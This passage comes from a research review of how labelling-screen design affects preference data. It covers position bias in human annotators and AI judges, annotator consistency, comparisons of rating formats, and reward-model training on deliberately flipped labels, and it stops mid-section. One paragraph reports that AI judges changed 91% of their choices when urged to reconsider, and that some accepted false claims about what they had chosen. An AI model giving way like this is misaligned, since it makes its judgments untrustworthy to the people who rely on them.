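PRISM, which showed people up to four answers on a screen, is the closest human test. Bakshi and colleagues analysed ratings from 1,396 people. After adjusting for each model's usual score, they found a correlation of 0.14 between the ratings of two answers on the same screen from unrelated models. The correlation was 0.50 for two versions of one model, 0.27 for two sizes of one model and 0.33 for other models from the same company. Participants who rated one answer higher than usual therefore tended to do the same for an answer from a related model.

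People's choices shifted much less than their ratings, and the shift was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1. When both appeared, the odds that people chose an unrelated model over one of them were about 1.5 times as high as when no related model was present (interval 1.1 to 2.0). Choices did not shift detectably for different sizes of the same model or for other models from the same company. PRISM contained only two pairs of versions, so the effect may be specific to those Claude models and not apply to near-copies in general.

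### The small gain from a correction

Bakshi and colleagues also tried to correct Arena's scores by adding six parameters, which gave each kind of relation its own multiplier and its own tendency to tie. On votes set aside for testing, the uncorrected log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. The multipliers alone reduced this error to about 4%.

Across all the test votes, the average penalty for wrong predictions fell by only about 0.1%, almost entirely because ties were predicted better. The leaderboard also changed little, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. Model scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two versions or sizes swapped places.

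The correction might also fail on new models. When the researchers estimated it from the 2024 votes and applied it unchanged to the 2025 release, the gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero. The 2024 multipliers also made the predicted odds between related models slightly too lopsided.

A company that wants to know whether a new version of its model beats the old one can avoid the problem by comparing the two directly. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate with a typical error of three percentage points. Estimating the win rate from ordinary scores, which came from votes against other models, left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many votes the company collected.

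### Dropping inconsistent annotators

Some audits measure how consistently each annotator rates similar material, rather than the effects of position and composition. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases where the same person had rated very similar material twice. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%.

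The PluriHarms figure is an imperfect measure of rater consistency because the researchers used software to find similar prompts, and some of the matches were loose. They judged that four of the seven pairs differed in a way that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its match asked about teenagers aged 14 to 16. A rater who scored these differently was not necessarily being inconsistent. Among the three pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

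The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings that were, on average, 13 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Across the data, inconsistency and harm ratings had a correlation of −0.65. Dropping the most inconsistent annotators therefore raised the average rating, and it also reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency does not average out like random noise.

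Part of that correlation may come from the scale. Someone who scores nearly every prompt at 100 is very strict and perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. A filter for consistency could then select strict people without selecting more careful ones. Dropping people can also easily change a small panel's verdict. If nine people split five to four and a project drops four of them at random, the majority reverses 36% of the time. A useful test would therefore compare dropping inconsistent people with dropping the same number at random. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their filter would improve a reward model.

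Set size and position within a set can't explain the reversed verdicts, because PluriHarms participants rated the prompts one at a time. A person's two ratings may have differed because of the wording, a lapse in attention, a shift in standards during the session, or a real difference between the prompts.

In PRISM, set composition could be one cause of inconsistent scores. The participant who gave one greeting three very different scores may have seen it beside different answers each time. A plain greeting could look poor beside a warmer one and excellent beside a reply that ignored the user. The participant may instead have had no real preference, and repeated ratings can't distinguish the two explanations when the other answers also change.

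Ghafouri and colleagues define a measure that would isolate the effect of order: the share of pairs on which an annotator makes the same choice when the two responses swap places. Measuring it requires planned repeats, in which the same annotator sees a pair again in reversed order.

### Position bias in AI judges

This test is easy to run on AI judges, because a developer can show a model the same pair in both orders without it remembering the first showing. Mikhailov and colleagues ran it on 12 judges. On average, a judge chose the first response in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second response in both orders in 4.2%. The table shows how much the judges differed.

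| Judge | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

The stronger judges had much less position bias, and all 12 judges are older than today's leading models. A judge with no overall position bias can still be inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured neither position, but swapping the responses changed its verdict in 22% of comparisons. Some of these changes were between a winner and a tie.

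Even the direction of the bias varies. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time. The random order is informative here because the judge saw the responses in that order. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three older models compare résumés and paint colours. The models favoured the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were poor. Li and Epley found the reverse in people, so AI judges can't stand in for human annotators in research on position effects.

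As with people, the bias is strongest when the options are close in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that it almost disappeared when one model was much better than the other.

Position bias also varies among larger sets. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a judge chose among four images, with every image shown in every slot. It picked the first slot 52.5% of the time and the others 20.4%, 14.4% and 12.8%. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked five text responses, and the response in each slot was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to an even 20%. The two studies used different materials and judges, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of set size.

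A large position bias need not distort the comparison a researcher cares about. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed 27 experiments in which AI judges chose between two texts in both orders. Order decided the outcome for 40% of items in the median experiment and 84% in the worst. Yet in the four sets of results used to test whether judges favour their own writing, removing the items decided by order changed the result by only 0.1 percentage points. The bias was equally strong whether or not the pair included the judge's own text, so it cancelled out.

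Reward models score each response separately, so the order of the responses does not bias their judgments. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation (2026)* found no effect of order in reward models. For general-purpose AI judges, the share of verdicts that matched programmers' preferences fell by 8 to 24 percentage points when a verdict had to be right in both orders to count. A reward model can still learn a bias from labels that people or AI judges gave to responses shown in an unbalanced order. Because the model's own scores do not depend on order, they would not reveal where that bias came from.

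## Experiments comparing annotation interfaces

The audits used existing labels, usually collected with a single kind of interface. To find out which kind works best, researchers have to give people the same items in two formats and compare the answers. They have done this with legal documents, translations, paintings, robot videos and brain scans. No one appears to have done it with people judging ordinary chatbot responses in sets of different sizes, so the main argument for larger sets is still based on arithmetic.

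### Information per judgment

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a task has N equally likely answers and people make no mistakes, each answer carries log₂ N bits, so a choice between two responses gives 1 bit.

In a *best-worst choice*, the annotator marks only the best and the worst response in a set. With four responses, there are four options for best and three remaining for worst, giving 12 possible answers, or 3.6 bits. If the annotator marks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. This settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

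| Task | Possible answers | Bits | Bits per response read | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1 of 1 |
| Pick the best of 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 3 of 6 |
| Best and worst of 4 | 12 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 5 of 6 |
| Rank 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 6 of 6 |
| Best and worst of 9 | 72 | 6.2 | 0.69 | 15 of 36 |
| Rank 9 | 362,880 | 18.5 | 2.05 | 36 of 36 |

By this measure, ranking four responses gives 2.3 times as much information per response read as comparing two. The ratio was 1.9 in the earlier calculation from the Plackett-Luce model, which allows for noise.

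Human error greatly reduces these figures. Suppose annotators contradict their own settled preference in one comparison out of five, the rate that would explain the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Each comparison then gives only 0.28 bits of information about that preference, and two give 0.56. A best-worst choice among four responses, which requires as much reading as two comparisons, gives the same amount of information if annotators identify both the best and the worst correctly 41% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other 11 possible answers.

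That is a modest standard. If four responses are evenly spaced in quality and annotators can tell neighbouring ones apart 80% of the time, Luce's model implies that they should get both right about 57% of the time. The larger set could make their choices noticeably less accurate and still provide more information. Only an experiment can show how much accuracy people lose.

### Simulations and the errors they assume

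Huang and Perez (2018), in *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring*, used a simulation to decide how many items to show at once. They were building a system to rank a financial institution's customers by money-laundering risk, and wanted experts to mark the most and least risky customer in each set. In the simulation, each of 188 customer profiles appeared once per questionnaire, so every set size required the same amount of reading. Pairs gave the largest errors in the final risk scores. Sets of three or more did about equally well, with the smallest errors at four and five.

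The simulated experts never made a mistake at any set size, a limitation that Huang and Perez acknowledge. The result therefore can't show whether real experts would do better with four profiles than with two. The real experts who later labelled the profiles saw only sets of four.

The simulation shows that best-worst sets can be too large even for a perfect judge. A profile of middling risk is the most or least risky in a set of four 25% of the time, but in a set of nine less than 1% of the time. Experts would almost never mark such profiles in large sets, so their choices would reveal little about the order of profiles in the middle of the range.

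In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) simulated error-prone judges comparing 1,000 imaginary texts with bias scores from 1 to 1,000. The judges identified the more biased text 80% of the time when two scores were 90 points apart. After three rounds of ranking texts in lists of ten, the resulting order had a correlation of 0.93 with the true order. Comparing pairs for 24 rounds reached 0.92 at eight times the cost. That ratio partly reflects diminishing returns, since a pairwise version that stopped comparing the most and least biased texts early reached 0.89 at 40% of the cost of the full 24 rounds.

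Two assumptions in the simulation favour the lists. The first is that the judges' error rate depends only on the gap between two scores, so ranking ten texts is as accurate as comparing two. The second is that a list of ten takes the same work as five pairs, which counts the reading but not the comparing. If an annotator compared all 45 pairs in each list, the entire saving in work would disappear. Even with these assumptions, lists did worse than pairs when both supplied the same number of comparisons. Haak and Schaer then tested the method with AI judges, but left human annotators out of the study.

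### Pairs against single ratings

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test with AI responses. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks, varying the prompt to produce three levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each task, and also chose between pairs of answers. The pairwise choices matched the intended quality order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.15 for the rubric scores, and took less than half the time.

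Individual choices were still unreliable. The lawyers picked the answer intended to be better in 67% of paired comparisons, compared with 54% when the researchers inferred the winner from rubric scores. The overall ranking was nearly correct because the lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of answers.

The rubric result may be weak because the prompts changed qualities that the rubrics didn't cover, so lawyers who followed the rubrics could not reward those changes. A rubric also differs from the single overall rating that InstructGPT's annotators gave, so the study doesn't show that pairwise comparisons work better than overall ratings.

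Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested pairwise comparisons against ratings using 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts in each of three categories of painting scored every work in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition. After two days' rest, the same experts compared 612 pairs from their category. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on only 29% when the researchers inferred their verdicts from the ratings.

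Comparing the paintings in pairs took 108 hours of the experts' time, and rating them took seven. Pairs still did better when Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgments or the number of experts. These checks don't show whether 108 hours of ratings from a much larger group would have been better than the pairs. The experts already knew the paintings when they began comparing them, which may have improved the pairwise results.

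Individual experts chose painting A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons, and chance could not plausibly produce a rate of 70% over 612 pairs. As with PRIMEAPE, either a preference for one side or the order of the list used to form the pairs could explain this. Zhao and colleagues describe the screen, the workflow and the quality checks in detail but do not mention randomizing the sides. They had picked paintings from good, medium and poor groups, and may have listed the good ones first.

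If all five experts saw the paintings on the same sides, a shared preference for one side would have raised their agreement, but probably not by much. Two experts who each pick the left of two equally good paintings 60% of the time will agree 52% of the time instead of 50%. So the higher agreement with pairs is probably real. The scores are more doubtful, because paintings that often appeared as A may have scored too high.

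Direct comparison helped less in a study of machine translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators judged the same translations in three formats, and the same three people judged each passage in every format. The table shows their agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
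|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choose the better of two, or call a tie | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Translators agreed slightly more when they chose the better of two translations than when they marked errors in one translation at a time, and choosing cost about a third less than marking errors. Agreement rose more when they saw both translations together and marked the errors. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 68% of the time if they saw both together and 27% if they saw them separately. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest on the shortest passages. The passages averaged 32 and 72 English words, much shorter than a typical chatbot response.

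Asking annotators to mark what they like and dislike may add little to the time they need. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long AI responses and 455 seconds to choose and also mark passages. Most of the time evidently goes to reading and deciding, so collecting more detail about a pair takes much less time than labeling a new one.

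Pairwise comparisons and individual ratings can also measure different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) gives an example in which people who compared two AI responses preferred the second because it was full of information and the first seemed dull. People who rated the responses one at a time marked the second down for the same density and for not following the instructions. When careful annotators disagree across formats like this, higher agreement within one format doesn't prove that it is closer to what users want.

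### Best-worst choice against rating scales

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) reports the experiment that advocates of best-worst scaling usually cite. Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one version, 20 workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, workers marked the most positive and most negative terms in sets of four, and they judged as many sets in total as there were ratings in the first version.

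To measure reliability, the researchers split the answers randomly into two halves and correlated the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings. When workers rated a term again, minutes to days later, they gave a different score 37% of the time.

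The comparison counts a best-worst choice from a set of four terms as one annotation, the same as a rating of a single term. Best-worst choices reached a reliability of 0.95 with only 30% as many annotations as ratings needed, but annotators had to read 20% more terms. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, which take almost no time to read, but it would matter a great deal for chatbot responses and could cancel out the time saved.

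*The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) compared how long the two methods took. Four trained linguists looked for bias in sentences that praised a colleague. They took about 25 seconds to assign a sentence to a category and about 60 seconds to make best-worst choices in a set of four. The best-worst choices took less time per sentence shown, but each sentence had to appear in several sets, so judging 107 sentences took three and a half hours, compared with 45 minutes using categories. The share of linguists who saw bias in a sentence correlated at 0.72 with its best-worst score, so the category labels recovered much of the same ordering.

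Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, reached a similar conclusion about sliders. They ranked product reviews from negative to positive through repeated best-worst choices, then had ten people rate each of 100 reviews in several other formats. A single slider was the quickest format and gave results close to the best-worst ranking, so they concluded that researchers can use it as a cheaper substitute.

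Han and colleagues also collected slider ratings for 8,000 replies in short dialogues, most of them written by AI models. When several people rated the same reply, their scores correlated at only about 0.3. People largely agree on whether a book review is positive, but much less on whether a reply is good. The study did not collect best-worst choices for the dialogues, so nobody knows whether those would have been more consistent than the slider ratings.

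Best-worst studies usually put each item into about eight sets to score it. A preference dataset usually has only a few chatbot responses to each prompt, which all fit into a single set. Annotators would then read each response once, which would avoid most of the extra cost that Glenn and colleagues found.

### Comparing whole groups and sorting

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to judge many items at once. Ten reinforcement learning specialists watched clips of a simulated one-legged robot and gave feedback to teach it to move to the right. The standard screen had them choose between two clips, while the new one showed a circular chart of all the clips, arranged by similarity, and let them pick two groups to compare. Each person used both screens for 21 minutes, and the researchers counterbalanced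 the order.

The specialists produced 87% more preferences with the group screen than with pairs. Their error rate, judged by the robot's true objective, was 10.8% with the group screen and 12.8% with pairs. Robots trained on the group-screen preferences scored higher on average (1,043 against 648), but with ten people that difference could be due to chance. Participants found the group screen more mentally demanding.

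"Preferences" here means pairs that the software derived from each judgment. If a person preferred a group of eight clips to a group of five, the software created eight pairs. Creating every possible pair (40 in this example) had often led to worse robots, a problem similar to the overfitting in InstructGPT. As with rankings, one mistaken judgment produces several wrong pairs.

When every method supplied the same number of preferences in the team's simulations, groups picked by the software did worse than pairs. Groups picked by a simulated user did better than those picked by the software, but not reliably better than pairs. Group comparison therefore seems to help mainly by producing more preferences and by letting people choose informative comparisons. The drawback for preference data is that annotators who choose what to compare also decide which responses the dataset covers.

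People can watch several short clips at once, but they have to read eight essays one at a time. Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their design would scale to the range of responses a language model can produce.

Sorting reduces the number of judgments while still showing only two items at a time. In Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, two technicians ranked 50 brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had blurred them. In one version, they compared all 1,225 pairs. In the other, a standard sorting program chose each pair based on their earlier answers, and they made an average of 209 comparisons. The more experienced technician finished in 10.6 minutes with sorting and 25.1 minutes with all pairs. The technicians' agreement was 0.77 with sorting and 0.71 with all pairs, but two people are too few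 to show that sorting improves agreement.

A complete ranking of 50 items carries 214 bits of information, so about 209 answers, which could include ties, is close to the fewest that could produce one. That leaves almost no redundant answers to reveal mistakes. A sorting program treats each answer as correct and skips pairs whose order it can infer, so the result always looks consistent. Sorting would also save few comparisons in most preference collection. Four responses need up to five comparisons instead of six, though nine need about 19 instead of 36.

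### Design choices and the evidence for them

The table lists the main decisions in designing a labelling screen and the strength of the evidence for each. "Strong" means several independent experiments, or a mathematical argument with few assumptions, support the choice. "Moderate" means at least one good comparison supports it, but there are doubts about whether the result carries over to chatbot responses. "Weak" means the evidence is mostly indirect.

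| Decision | Best-supported option | Evidence | Tested with people judging AI output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison or separate scores | Comparison | Moderate | Yes, in law and translation |
| Sides | Randomize for each annotator and task, and store the order | Strong | No, borrowed from laboratory and ballot studies |
| Display | All responses visible together | Moderate | Partly, in translation |
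| Ties | Allow them, or let annotators mark guesses | Weak | Indirectly, in audits |
| Rating before ranking | Unknown | None | Common practice, but no comparison |
| Two responses or four | Two if long, up to four if short | Weak | No |
| More than four responses | Only for items people can judge at a glance | Weak | Robot videos only |
| Session length | Short blocks with breaks | Weak | No |
| Repeated pairs | Hidden repeats, half with sides swapped | Strong for measuring noise | Yes, in small studies |

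Randomizing which answer appears on the left is the easiest recommendation to follow, provided that the software draws the order separately for each annotator. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators judged each of 400 pairs of answers in random left-right order. With separate draws, about 50 people would see each arrangement, and any preference for one side would nearly cancel within every pair. A single draw per pair would show all 100 annotators the same arrangement, so the preference would not cancel within that pair.

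Part of the evidence for showing responses together comes from experiments with foods and pictures, in which position effects shrank when people could see every option again before choosing. Song and colleagues add that people notice more when they can compare texts directly. Neither study tested responses too long to fit on a screen, and annotators who have to scroll may still read them one after the other.

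The evidence is mixed on whether annotators should be allowed to call ties. One reason to allow ties is that annotators often can't reproduce weak preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response three days later in 74% of cases where they had called it "much better", but in only 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Forcing a choice also risks position bias, which observers in laboratory detection tasks showed when they guessed. But annotators can call a tie to avoid thinking. Zhao and colleagues' experts called ties in 0% to 26% of comparisons, and those who called more ties agreed less with the other experts.

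A reasonable compromise is to require a choice but let annotators mark it as a guess, as some of those laboratory tasks did. The developer can then drop the guesses or give them less weight. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* reports 18% higher agreement for its hesitation format than for two-way choices, but its groups were small, so this result is as uncertain as its findings on fatigue.

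Many projects, including InstructGPT and HelpSteer2-Preference, ask annotators to rate each response before comparing them. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators check each response for accuracy, safety and format before choosing between them. Rating first gives annotators a reason to read everything. It could also make them choose whichever response they scored higher, which would carry scoring errors into the preference labels. A project could easily test this by having a random half of its annotators compare first.

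The gap between theory and evidence is largest for set size. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), six workers ranked 13 AI outputs for each of 50 instructions, which implies 78 pairs per ranking. The work was split into five rounds to avoid overwhelming the workers. This shows that people will complete such a task for pay, but not that they can distinguish the eighth-best output from the ninth. A proper test would give annotators equal hours with pairs and with sets of four, then check which labels better predict separate, very careful judgments. Equal hours matter because most published comparisons instead match the number of answers, which favours whichever format demands more work per answer.

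The advice on session length comes mainly from surveys and choice experiments, where declines were usually small. Check questions can catch the worst inattention as it happens. Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021), in *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, inserted questions with known answers into a best-worst task and told workers at once when they got one wrong. They stopped anyone who scored below about 70% and discarded their answers. In preference labelling, check questions need one obviously better response, so they catch people who click at random but not those who favour one position when the choice is close.

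Repeated pairs measure label noise but are a poor way to judge individual annotators. Zhao and colleagues gave each expert 30 repeated pairs and found agreement rates of 78% to 93%. With that many repeats, an expert whose true rate is 85% would typically score between 78% and 92% by chance.

Swapping the sides on half the repeats takes no extra effort, but it is an inefficient way to detect position bias. Suppose annotators pick the left of two equally good responses 60% of the time. They will choose the same response again in 52% of repeats with the original sides and 48% of repeats with the sides swapped. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 2,000 repeats of each kind. About 200 ordinary labels with randomized sides would be enough to detect the bias directly, if the project had recorded which response was on the left.

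## Training experiments with distorted labels

Some label errors barely affect the trained model, so a developer who finds a position effect in the labels still has to decide whether it is worth fixing. The direct test is to train the same model separately on two versions of the labels and compare the results. Researchers have done this with labels people gave on differently arranged screens, and more often with labels the researchers altered themselves.

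### Five layouts, five classifiers

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layout of a labelling task affects the trained model. They used the tweet dataset with five arrangements of the questions about hate speech and offensive language. Question order had already affected labels in an experiment published the year before, in which annotators called 46.6% of tweets hateful when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when the offensive language question came first.

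The team trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on 2,250 tweets labelled under each arrangement. They repeated each training run ten times and tested the models on 750 other tweets, using labels from all five arrangements. Each accuracy figure in the table is the average of the model's accuracy on tweets that annotators put in the category and its accuracy on tweets that they didn't.

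| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
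| All tweets for offensive language, then all again | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

When both questions about a tweet came one after the other, the rate of hate speech labels differed by 1.4 points between the two orders, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as highly significant, but with about 9,000 labels in each group it is only about two standard errors, even if every label is independent. Putting both questions on one screen had a larger effect, lowering the rate of "offensive" labels by about seven points compared with using two screens.

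The one-screen layout also produced the most unusual classifier for offensive language. Its predictions had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.68 to 0.75 with those of the other four models, which agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. No model stood out for hate speech.

Some of the disagreement between models would have arisen even with identical layouts, because a different group of annotators labeled the tweets in each layout, with only three labels per tweet. No two groups used the same layout, so this effect can't be separated from the effect of layout. Models also did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others, so there is little sign that they learned quirks specific to a layout.

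A layout that makes people more willing to say "offensive" would matter less for preference labels, because it would affect both responses. On a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on the model's threshold for calling something offensive, the one-screen model scored one to two points below the others, compared with two to three points in the table.

### Unnoticed swaps and flipped labels

After the experiment in which annotators missed 91% of 200 covert swaps of their own choices, Wu ran one on reward models. Of the 50 annotators, 39 missed all four of their swaps. In 34.5% of the swaps, the annotator's explanation fitted the response they had chosen, so missing a swap did not always mean forgetting the original choice. In 21% the explanation fitted the substitute, and most of the others were too vague to match to either response.

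The 91% suggests that annotators would be poor at catching a label that the software had recorded wrongly. It is not an error rate for labels, because the swap came after the person had chosen and didn't change the recorded label. Wu mentions one such fault in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where a scoring bug went unnoticed for months. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

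AI judges were better at noticing false claims about what they had chosen, but they readily changed their choices under pressure. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the rest between 4% and 33%. Some models relied on rereading their own reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first answer contained only a choice. When Wu instead urged the models to reconsider a choice, the typical model changed it 91% of the time.

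Wu took Anthropic's public set of 160,800 human comparisons and flipped a randomly chosen share of the labels, so that the rejected response was marked as preferred. Wu then trained two reward models on the data: DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with two billion. Wu measured their accuracy on unaltered test pairs and their *margin*, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The margin halved when Wu flipped 16.3% of the labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell much more slowly. For DeBERTa, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5.

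Most of this contrast comes from random flips shrinking the gap between two responses without changing which is ahead. If a fraction f of labels flip, a true share p becomes p(1 − 2f) + f. With one label in ten flipped, a share of 95% becomes 86%, and the score gap falls from 2.9 to 1.8. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports the same pattern, in which accuracy held up while the model's predicted probabilities moved toward 50%.

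By the same formula, a model that reproduced the recorded shares exactly would lose half its margin by the time 25% of labels were flipped. Gemma kept at least half its margin until 32.6% were flipped, so the margin must have depended on more than the information in the labels. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

A model's accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many of its individual predictions change. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 11.3% of test pairs compared with the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would occur between any two training runs, even with identical labels.

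Wu then used the distorted reward models to choose among 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. With half the labels flipped, the chosen responses were no better than random picks. Every distorted model's scores for its own picks still rose with the number of responses available, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. A rising reward is therefore not evidence that the labels are sound.

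### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu's last training test is the most relevant because position effects change labels mainly when two responses are close, whereas random flips affect every kind of pair equally. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's ranking of the two responses changed on 40% of test pairs when the close pairs were reversed and 23% when the clear pairs were, compared with 20% when a random 30% of labels were flipped.

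It is hard to tell from this result whether position effects do unusual harm because they fall on the most sensitive pairs, since simple arithmetic predicts the opposite result. If the better response in a close pair wins 55% of the time, reversing every label changes its share to 45%. Reversing the labels on a clear pair changes the share from 95% to 5%, which should mislead the model far more. Wu doesn't state how the margins were calculated, so it is uncertain which pairs counted as close.

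In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found instead that random errors and errors concentrated in close pairs did similar harm at equal error rates. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and treated a large reward model's preferences as the true ones. Raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, but by 20 to 30 points when more than 40% were.

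Gao and colleagues made errors more likely on close pairs, but the better response still won more often than not. Wu reversed every close pair, so the worse response won wherever the original label was right. A position effect in shuffled data resembles Gao and colleagues' distortion, since it moves results toward 50% but not past it.

Position effects may also change far fewer labels. The lean toward Response 2 in HelpSteer2-Preference corresponds to a slot bonus of about 0.13, which changes at most about 3% of labels, even on the closest pairs. The bonus of 0.79 from the identical wines would change up to 20%, but changing labels on nearly equal pairs loses little information.

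The best training method may depend on how many close pairs annotators get wrong. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) trained each reward model on 40,000 labels from simulated annotators who made most of their mistakes on close pairs. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Above that rate, models that learned to classify each response as a winner or a loser did better.

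### Distortions a model can learn

Errors that follow a pattern in the text can do more damage than random ones, because the model may learn the pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) flipped labels according to features such as response length. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of a small model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 61.8%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 51.9%. The drop at 10% is seven times the drop Wu found with random flips, but the models, data and training methods also differed.

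Accuracy again only partly predicted the quality of a model's writing. With 40% of labels flipped, Xu and colleagues' model could barely tell good responses from bad ones, but its own responses still beat those of its starting version 64% of the time. The rate was 67% with no added flips and 56% with 20% flipped.

Training methods designed for random label errors may fail when the errors have a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels so that shorter responses tended to win. When at least 20% of labels were flipped, a training method built to withstand noise did worse than ordinary DPO.

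Unlike length, position isn't part of the text, so a reward model that scores each response separately can't learn that the second slot is better. If the order is random, the position effect adds noise to the labels. But if a stronger or more formal model usually supplied the second response, the reward model can learn to favour that model's style, and the position effect then biases its scores.

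The order of responses can affect reward models that read both together. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order lowered one such model's accuracy on an instruction-following test from 75.8% to 29.6%. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a different position bias in models that score responses separately, which concerns where an answer appears within a text rather than where an annotator saw the response.

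Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a training test of a position effect in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They moved graded labels one step up or down HelpSteer2's preference scale. Average accuracy on a standard test was 84.6% when they moved every label and 84.3% with the original labels. They call this a systematic shift, but they chose each label's direction at random with even odds, whereas a position effect would push all the labels toward the same slot. A single step also can't turn a preference for one response into a preference for the other, because the scale has a neutral point between them.

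### Pairs that share a ranking

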